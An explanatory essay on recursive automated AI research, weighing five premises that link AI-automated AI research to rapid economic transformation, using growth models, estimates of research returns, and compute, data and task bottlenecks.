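# Recursive automated research and the claim that AI breakthroughs would quickly transform the economy

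## What the claim says, and the steps it depends on

In recursive automated research, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Some economists and AI researchers expect this loop to generate new ideas far faster than people can, first in AI and then across science and engineering. Some of them also forecast that it would radically transform the economy within a few years. Much of the dispute is about the step from new ideas to economic change.

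A new technology passes through three stages on that path. Invention finds a new idea, development turns it into a working product, and diffusion spreads the product through the economy. For an antibiotic, invention is finding a molecule that kills bacteria in a dish. Development ends, perhaps a decade later, with a licensed pill that a factory can make to a consistent standard. Diffusion continues until doctors prescribe the pill routinely.

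The fast view is that a large AI-driven flow of ideas would transform the economy within years. The slow view is that the effects would take decades to spread, however many ideas there are, because ideas still have to be tested, built and adopted.

### The five premises

The fast view rests on an argument with five premises:

1. AI takes over AI research.
2. AI progress then accelerates.
3. The resulting systems make many useful discoveries in other fields.
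4. Those discoveries soon become technologies that work.
5. The technologies spread fast enough, and matter enough, to transform output.

Premise 1 has the most visible support. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and they expect most AI research to be automated within a few years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. But they point out that companies might still employ people to do this research because of regulation or slow adoption.

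Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because full automation does not guarantee what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. This is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or hardware. More capable AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which builds still more capable AI. But ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a shortage of computing hardware or data may slow this loop. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if each gain in AI speeds up the next gains by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

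Premise 3 extends the argument beyond the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities (skill at improving AI algorithms and at similar tasks with easily checked answers) from broad capabilities (skill at economically valuable work in general). An AI system can quickly test whether a change to a training program helps. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the physical world. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more hopeful about biology. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote his prediction that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

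Premise 4 is about development. Chan and colleagues compare designing a virus with designing a vaccine. AI might speed up both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people must manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Most useful technologies resemble the vaccine in this respect.

Premise 5 contains two conditions, one on speed and one on weight in the economy. If a product that accounts for 2% of all spending became free and reached everyone within a day, the saving would still be only about 2% of output. Large effects need either improvements across much of the economy or new products that people value enough to spend heavily on.

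Economists measure the strength of each link in such a chain by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If a laboratory adds 1% to its staff and therefore makes 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to staff is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues find the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities around it, and the same arithmetic works for the open chain from AI research capacity to discoveries, from discoveries to working technologies, and from working technologies to output. Suppose research capacity rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.9 at each of the three links, output rises 5.4-fold (10 to the power 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If it is 0.5 at each, output rises by a third. These numbers are illustrative, and real elasticities change as one input becomes plentiful and another scarce. But the fast view can fail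 because several links are moderately weak, even if no single premise is plainly false.

### A short history

The British mathematician I. J. Good described nearly every step more than sixty years ago. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with medicine among the fields making "giant strides every month", and guessed that the date would be 1978. An editor of the volume added a note objecting that some scientific problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often cited as 1965) is better known and gave the loop its usual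 name, the "intelligence explosion".

Economists came to this subject while trying to explain ordinary growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial countries contradicts theories in which a larger research effort yields faster growth. In his own model, the long-run growth rate depends on factors such as population growth, which limits the supply of researchers. Machines that can do research would lift that limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what might then happen to growth and described bottlenecks that could prevent it from exploding. A bottleneck, or weak link, is a necessary step that limits the whole process because speeding up the other steps cannot make up for it. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, restated the hopeful and fearful case for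 general readers around a hypothetical "PASTA", a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Cunningham and colleagues consider Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework an early formal model of how an AI takeoff would unfold. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most widely read defence of the slow view, and argues that people and institutions set the pace of adoption.

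### Accepting the loop and doubting the economic forecast

Someone can accept premises 1 and 2 and reject 4 and 5 without contradiction. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the research loop requires a link from AI capability to better algorithms, but not one from AI capability to economic output. AI's ability to improve AI could therefore grow faster and faster while GDP carried on much as before.

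*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay in an online newsletter, accepts that AI will shorten the time needed for each gain in model capability, and that a period of very high economic growth may lie ahead. But it is sceptical of a runaway takeoff in the wider economy within this decade, because legal compliance, old computer systems, power supplies and the building of physical plant would delay the effects of better models. Chan and colleagues want governments to treat recursive automated research as urgent, but they also write that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress significantly, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

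Aghion and colleagues make the same point with the most extreme case. They divide all tasks into cognitive and physical ones and suppose that an AI system improves its own cognitive ability without limit, reaching infinite intelligence in finite time. They argue that if physical tasks are essential to production, the direct effect on the production of goods may be modest. The superintelligence could still raise output indirectly, by inventing ways to make physical work vastly more productive. So even with unlimited intelligence, the argument depends on premises 3 and 4.

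A defender of the fast view can reply that we should expect a superintelligence to take this indirect route, finding ways around slow steps as well as through them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a historical example that supports both sides. In the 1990s, Indian drug makers got around Western research bottlenecks by inventing far cheaper manufacturing processes, but they still needed years of trial, regulatory work and institutional change before they reshaped the industry. A way around a bottleneck is itself a new technology that takes time to develop and spread.

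Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Karnofsky defines PASTA as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement, including designing experiments and manufacturing processes. Anyone who starts from PASTA has already granted premise 3 and much of premise 4, leaving only the delays that don't consist of human work, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow. Premise 1 assumes only a system that can do AI research, and definitions can't settle whether that system would quickly lead to PASTA.

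The later premises also affect the earlier ones. Training frontier models takes enormous capital, and investors will not provide it indefinitely without revenue from customers. If diffusion is slow, money for computing hardware may run short, which weakens premise 2. Conversely, Cunningham and colleagues show that if AI raises output or an AI company's revenue, and the proceeds buy more hardware, this economic loop can help sustain an acceleration that the research loop could not sustain alone. Anyone confident that diffusion will be slow therefore has some reason to be less confident that AI progress will be fast.

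### How much growth would count as a transformation

At 2% growth a year, output doubles in 35 years. At 4% it doubles in about 18 years, at 10% in a little over 7, and at 30% in about 2.6. After ten years, an economy is 22% larger if it grows at 2% a year and almost fourteen times as large if it grows at 30%.

Writers use "transformation" for almost any point on this range. Agrawal and colleagues would call a rise from 2% to 4% transformational, because countries have found even small lasting improvements hard to achieve. Forecasters usually use "explosive growth" to mean output growing at least about ten times faster than today. In growth models, "explosive growth" means a growth rate that keeps rising, whatever its starting level. Doubling the growth rate requires much weaker versions of premises 4 and 5 than multiplying it by ten, and evidence against 30% growth may not be evidence against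 4% growth.

The source of the growth matters as well as its size. Total factor productivity (TFP), economists' usual measure of technological progress, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Capital deepening is growth in the equipment and structures available to each worker. Growth in output per worker is roughly TFP growth plus the product of capital's share of income and the growth of capital per worker. With a capital share of one third, 1% TFP growth and 3% growth in capital per worker give 2% growth in output per worker. A boom in data-centre construction could therefore raise output through capital deepening even if AI had not yet made any useful discoveries outside its own field.

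Two prominent growth economists give very different figures for AI's effect on growth. Agrawal and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is likely to add at most 0.55% to TFP and 0.90% to GDP in total over ten years. In a thought experiment, not a forecast, Charles Jones considers growth of 10% a year, which would make the economy 2.6 times as large over the same period. The figures differ mainly because Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on science, which he thinks is unlikely to be large within ten years, while Jones bases his scenario on machines that produce ideas. Acemoglu is in effect assuming that the chain breaks before premise 5.

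### A delay and a capacity limit

In this debate, a "slow" step may be one that takes a long time or one that can handle only so many cases at once. The two meanings lead to very different forecasts.

Suppose researchers in one field of medicine find ten drug candidates a year. One in ten works, and each successful candidate takes 15 years to go from discovery to use, so patients get one new treatment a year. AI then raises the number of candidates to a hundred a year, of the same average quality. If the 15-year delay is the only obstacle, patients still get one new treatment a year for the first 15 years, then ten a year after that. If hospitals instead have trial places for only ten candidates a year, ninety join the queue each year, and patients keep getting one new treatment a year for as long as the number of places stays the same.

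| | New treatments by year 30 | New treatments by year 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Research without AI | 30 | 60 |
| Ten times the candidates, 15-year delay only | 165 | 465 |
| The same, with ten trial places a year | 30 | 60 |
| The same, with twenty trial places a year | 45 | 105 |

Because of the delay, patients miss nine extra treatments a year for fifteen years, 135 in all. That loss then stays fixed, while the loss from the capacity limit grows every year. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* compares this kind of limit to a class project in which nobody can leave until every student has finished, so making the quick students quicker does not get anyone home earlier.

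Hospitals can raise a capacity limit by adding trial places, and AI might make better use of the existing ones by screening out drugs that would fail. If it could predict perfectly which drugs work, all ten places would go to those drugs, and the trials would yield ten treatments a year. A delay can have a lasting effect on progress when each round of discovery depends on the results of the one before. If researchers need a new working instrument before they can ask the next question, and each instrument takes 15 years, they can complete only four rounds in 60 years, however many ideas each round contains.

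Clinical trials are slow in both ways, since they take years and need patients, doctors and money. Someone who defends the slow view by citing only how long such steps take has shown that the transformation would come later. To show that it would also be smaller, they need evidence that some capacity is hard to expand or that rounds of work cannot overlap.

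## How automated AI research could speed itself up

AI companies already hand much of their research to AI, so premise 1 is partly true today, but the evidence for how far it is true comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports, as cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how the company made this estimate. It sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. But Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which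 tasks AI has taken over.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders in-house had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. But the figure doesn't measure how much the AI coders contributed to research, and the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

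Estimates of how much AI companies benefit from using AI are weaker. In a survey, Anthropic staff said the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers a similar question and got answers of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and its Mythos Preview model did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

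Evidence from whole research projects is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can be less demanding than the main conference. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often AI fails, but they can reveal poor choices of what to study, which a count of code or staff hours would miss.

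AI has automated a lot of AI research but not all of it. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from this trend and tentatively expect AI to handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose AI can do every task in AI research, and a company runs many copies of its best system as researchers. These copies find a way to make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies, or more capable ones. The company puts the new copies to work as researchers, and they find the next improvement.

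Chan and colleagues focus on software because this feedback loop can run quickly. A company can use better software almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The automated workforce could also be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers, and that an expert-level system costs no more to run than current ones.

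Whether such a workforce keeps accelerating depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Most analyses use the law of motion for ideas that comes from Jones's 1995 growth model:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

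The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. When researchers can work in parallel without losing productivity (λ = 1), r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

In most fields, R grows only when someone hires more people. With full automation, R can grow without hiring, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The next doubling needs 1.78 times the work and takes 0.89 times as long if r is 1.2, compared with 2.69 times the work and 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7.

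The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 19 days | 3.4 years |

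Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. But automation could still matter a great deal when r is below 1. If r were 0.7 and automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would at first be ten times as fast, and efficiency would rise about 200-fold before progress slowed to its original pace.

### What past research suggests about r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the growth of research effort. Their central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with large uncertainty. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two subfields extend well below 1. Tadepalli's survey of the literature includes an earlier estimate for computer chess, with a central value of 0.83.

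Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from recent evidence that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. With these numbers, the pace of progress would rise more than tenfold after nine doublings, which would take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. They state that this requires full automation, a constant r and no other bottleneck.

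A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models in this literature cap λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Perhaps the estimate includes gains that came from the computing power researchers were acquiring at the same time. If we keep the same r but set λ to 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up still arrives quickly, after about 23 months instead of 17.

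The value of r makes much more difference. With λ at 1, software has to become about 130 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast if r is 1.9, and a million times as efficient if r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues accept that r must drop below 1 eventually, since AI will run into computational and physical limits, and nobody knows whether a millionfold gain is available before then. An r only slightly above 1 may therefore produce little acceleration.

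The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting the names on published papers. Their data covers a period when computing power was growing fast, and some of the progress they attributed to ideas may have needed the extra chips, which would make the true r lower. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, gains in capability are worth more than these estimates imply.

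### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Full automation is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research to make acceleration self-sustaining. Their condition follows from the same law of motion.

Suppose AI software becomes 1% more efficient. Because ideas are now harder to find, this alone changes the pace of improvement (dA/dt) by only 1 − β per cent. But the extra efficiency also makes AI more capable, by c per cent. Each 1% of capability adds e per cent to effective research effort, and each 1% of effort adds λ per cent to the pace. The total effect is (1 − β) + λ × e × c. It has to exceed 1, since otherwise the pace rises by no more than efficiency itself and the growth rate doesn't increase. Rearranged, the condition is:

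(λ/β) × e × c > 1

The factor λ/β is r again. e is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more efficiency, assuming that an efficiency gain raises capability as much as an equal increase in computing power. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%, or each round of the loop will produce a smaller efficiency gain than the one before.

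There is almost no direct evidence on e, so the paper's estimate is rough and generous. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is real and came entirely from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

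This result is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average over sixteen points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points are worth more than the early ones. The 15% depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. They use threefold growth a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year that covers every stage of building a model. With the tenfold figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the generous estimate would exceed. Counting the recent surge in AI-run coding as research input would push the threshold back up. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

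Chan and colleagues cite this work and agree that today's gains fall short. This is consistent with their own calculation because full automation changes e and c. When AI does all the research and efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run, 1% more efficiency means 1% more research effort, so e × c equals 1 and only r matters. At present, 9% per point gives an e × c of about 0.6. Between now and full automation, each task that AI takes over raises e × c, and the evidence on premise 1 suggests that AI is taking over tasks quickly. I think this is the best reason to expect the 9% figure to be out of date soon.

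### Computing power for experiments

Both calculations assume that nothing else runs short. Computing power is the most likely to run short, because AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million researchers can't run more tests than a thousand on the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. They looked at how four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. If laboratories can easily replace staff with chips, they should have moved strongly towards chips.

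Whether automated research could accelerate on fixed hardware depends on how computing input is measured. When Whitfill and Wu measured it as raw computing power, a 1% rise in relative wages went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This suggests that researchers and computing power are good substitutes, so acceleration on fixed hardware is possible. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, the number per employee barely changed with relative wages. In that case, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments, and the feedback loop stalls unless ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

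Neither result deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and a different way of calculating chip prices lowers the 2.6 estimate to 0.9, just low enough for shortages to limit progress. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and they say it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

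Researchers may be able to work around a shortage of chips by learning from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and AI might get better at this or at choosing which experiments to run. More efficient software doesn't solve the shortage by itself, because a company that uses the savings to train a more capable model still needs just as many chips to test ideas at that model's scale.

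There is some reason to worry that automated research would need larger and larger training runs to keep up the pace of past progress. Tadepalli reports a reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 in which efficiency rose 6,930-fold, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Similar ideas might have achieved far less on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers found ideas suited to large runs because they expected large runs, and would look for other ideas if their hardware were fixed. The economic loop, in which revenue buys more chips, could also help, but it is slower than changing software.

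### Limits on parallel work

Even with unlimited chips, some work has to be done in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In the law of motion above, by contrast, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast for any fixed positive λ.

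Trammell adds a ceiling on the amount of research effort that a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise this ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, progress still accelerates, though later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. With this ceiling, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for acceleration on fixed inputs.

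Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together, though there could still be a limit. He also points out that copies of one model share blind spots, so a hundred of them may contribute little more than one.

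In an early measurement of the returns to extra AI effort, METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding more at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as weak returns to running more AI. The evidence comes from one task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run. It also doesn't show whether progress stopped because of crowding or because the agents lacked ability, since an agent that can find only easy improvements will stop when it runs out of them, however well it works with others.

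### Data

AI models learn from data, and better algorithms may not help if the data runs out. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress actually comes from better data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering out poor text, can be made only once.

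Companies have partly got around the shortage of data by having models practise on problems whose answers a program can check. The models then learn from their successful attempts. AI research suits this method well because its results are quick to check, and AI could also design the practice problems. A shortage of data therefore seems less likely to stop AI research from speeding itself up than to limit what the resulting systems can do, since this kind of practice may build narrow capabilities faster than broad ones.

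### The time a training run takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the forecast by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. For the forecast to hold, training runs must get much shorter, each run must bring several doublings, or most improvements must come without a new run.

All three are possible to some degree. More efficient training lets a company reach a given level of capability sooner, and developers can improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that the time each cycle takes, which he calls the generation time, can keep shrinking towards zero. Some cycles are very short. For example, an agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But that software is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the gains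 from rewriting it would soon run out if the model inside never changed.

Ord shows that how explosive growth can be depends on the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. If it has a minimum, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, however much each round adds. If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth speeds up while rounds are getting shorter and then settles at a steady rate, which could be modest or extremely high. With a gain of 20% per round, monthly rounds raise efficiency ninefold in a year, and weekly rounds raise it 13,000-fold. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite capability, which hardly anyone expects, but still allows a period of progress much faster than today's.

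### Tasks AI cannot yet do

Until automation is complete, the remaining human tasks may hold up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that can improve only one part of a training program. If two parts each use half the computing power and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100, the total falls by just under half. Progress is fast for a short time, then stops until AI can improve the other part.

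In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates everything, but progress can still accelerate on its own if two things improve fast enough. AI must keep taking over more of the remaining tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It must also need less computing power to run, or a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks with no more AI labour than before. How much the human tasks limit progress depends on how well other work can substitute for them. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, automating 90% of them lets people concentrate on the remaining 10%, and research can go at most ten times as fast. With Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution, the same 90% allows a speed-up of more than 300 times.

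He then estimates a separate r for each requirement, and both must exceed 1. He gets 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for cheaper running. When he varies the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. He warns that the 49% is not a probability of an intelligence explosion, and he leaves out computing power for experiments. The firmer finding is that cheaper running is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

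The 3.45 may be too high, however. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks that AI can do from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes with a 50% success rate. He calculates that each doubling of this horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, and he assumes a doubling time of 131 days. At that rate, AI would take over more than nine-tenths of the human-only work within a year. By Anthropic's own measure, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development under light supervision in August 2026. The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because succeeding at a task half the time is much easier than doing it reliably in a working laboratory. But AI has to work reliably to free researchers' time, so the tasks it can't yet do reliably could hold the loop back for longer than his baseline implies.

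## Whether faster AI progress brings discoveries in other fields

Even if AI research does speed itself up, premise 3 also requires useful discoveries in fields where an answer may take months or cost a lot. A chemist can't test whether a new electrode will last ten years in a car battery as quickly as an AI researcher can run a changed program.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so in Cunningham and colleagues' model it can run at full strength while broad capability lags.

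Whether broad capability lags depends on how strongly it responds to algorithmic efficiency, and on whether that response weakens as efficiency grows. For example, a 1% gain in efficiency might raise the pace of improvement by 1.2%, above the 1% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but also reduce the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency by 0.3%. After a tenfold gain, efficiency would be growing 1.6 times as fast as before, but the elasticity would have halved, so broad capability would be growing about a fifth more slowly.

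These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the elasticity for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the elasticity is roughly constant for capability as the ECI measures it, because scores have risen steadily with each multiplication of computing power. But the ECI combines benchmarks made up of tasks that someone can grade, so its steady trend is weak evidence about work that is hard to grade.

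The main reason to expect a lag is data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and more computing power might be enough for AI to beat people at improving algorithms. In other practical areas, AI might still lack the examples it needs to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their split between narrow and broad is a strong simplification. The real boundary is probably between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not, which puts much of mathematics and coding on the narrow side. AI research includes both kinds of task, since it is easy to check whether a model runs faster but hard to check whether a new design for models is better. If progress accelerates only on tasks that are easy to check, they expect solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles, and perhaps new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier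 fields.

Narrow progress could also lead to broader capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would remove much of the data shortage that holds back broad capability. This possibility matters a great deal to the fast view, but no one can yet say how likely it is.

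### Research as a collection of tasks

Even an AI with broad capabilities would speed up some parts of a research project more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a way to calculate the effect on the whole project. (He co-wrote the 2017 paper by Aghion and colleagues, while the 1995 growth model is by Charles Jones.) His model divides research into many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The speed of research in the model depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the whole.

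A project's overall speed depends on how the speeds of its tasks average out. With an ordinary average, a fast task makes up for a slow one, but with a harmonic mean, slow tasks hold back the whole project. For example, if two equally important tasks both run at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean only doubles.

Jones works through a case with a harmonic mean, in which machines do half of the tasks and take a third of the research budget. If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research goes only 2.25 times as fast. Machine tasks no longer take any time, which makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the money that used to pay for machines now pays for people, which multiplies the speed by 1.5 again.

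Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. The table gives the speed-up per dollar spent on research. Jones reports three of the limits in the last column, and the remaining figures follow from his formula.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | Speed-up if machines become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
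| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |

The estimated 225-fold speedup is questionable because it assumes that more money always makes research faster. In the estimate, perfect AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, leaving those that used to take a fifteenth of the time and a fifteenth of the money. Research therefore goes 15 times as fast, and spending the whole budget on the remaining tasks makes it go another 15 times as fast. But if the remaining work consists of waiting for animals to age, the extra money doesn't help, and the speedup is only 15-fold.

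AI is also only one kind of machine, and a better program doesn't, for example, make a telescope's mirror larger. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, the 2.25 in the first row falls to 1.44.

All of these figures depend on the harmonic mean. Jones bases this choice partly on an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated how strong bottlenecks are in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study found that weak inputs held back the whole in every field, and that the harmonic mean was about right for the median field. But it looked at how the contributions of different people combine, and AI may combine with people differently. As further support, Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

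Defenders of the fast view can answer that computers took over one task, while AI might take over nearly all of them. Jones would largely agree, since in his model the range of tasks AI can do matters far more than how well it does them. However, new tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper that he cites, Bronwyn Hall points out that computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still do a high share of the important ones.

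The model also implies that AI's effect on science varies by field, so a single figure for it is misleading. Jones thinks a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but that the gain may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

### Candidates, verified results and useful ideas

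Comparing fields is easier if we distinguish candidates, verified results and useful ideas. A candidate is a proposal that might be right, such as an unchecked proof or a predicted crystal. A verified result has survived a check that would probably have exposed it if it were wrong. A useful idea also lets people do something they want to do that was previously impossible or more expensive.

Claims about AI research are often based on the number of candidates, because candidates are the easiest to produce in large numbers. But extra candidates may add little where testing capacity is limited. Verified results are a better measure of progress, though some turn out to be old discoveries and others have no use. Premise 3 is true only if the number of useful ideas rises. Useful ideas can still be a long way from a working product, which premise 4 covers.

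### Mathematics

Ideas are easier to check in mathematics than in almost any other science. Checking them doesn't require a laboratory, and a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which breaks an argument into very small steps.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 open problems. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

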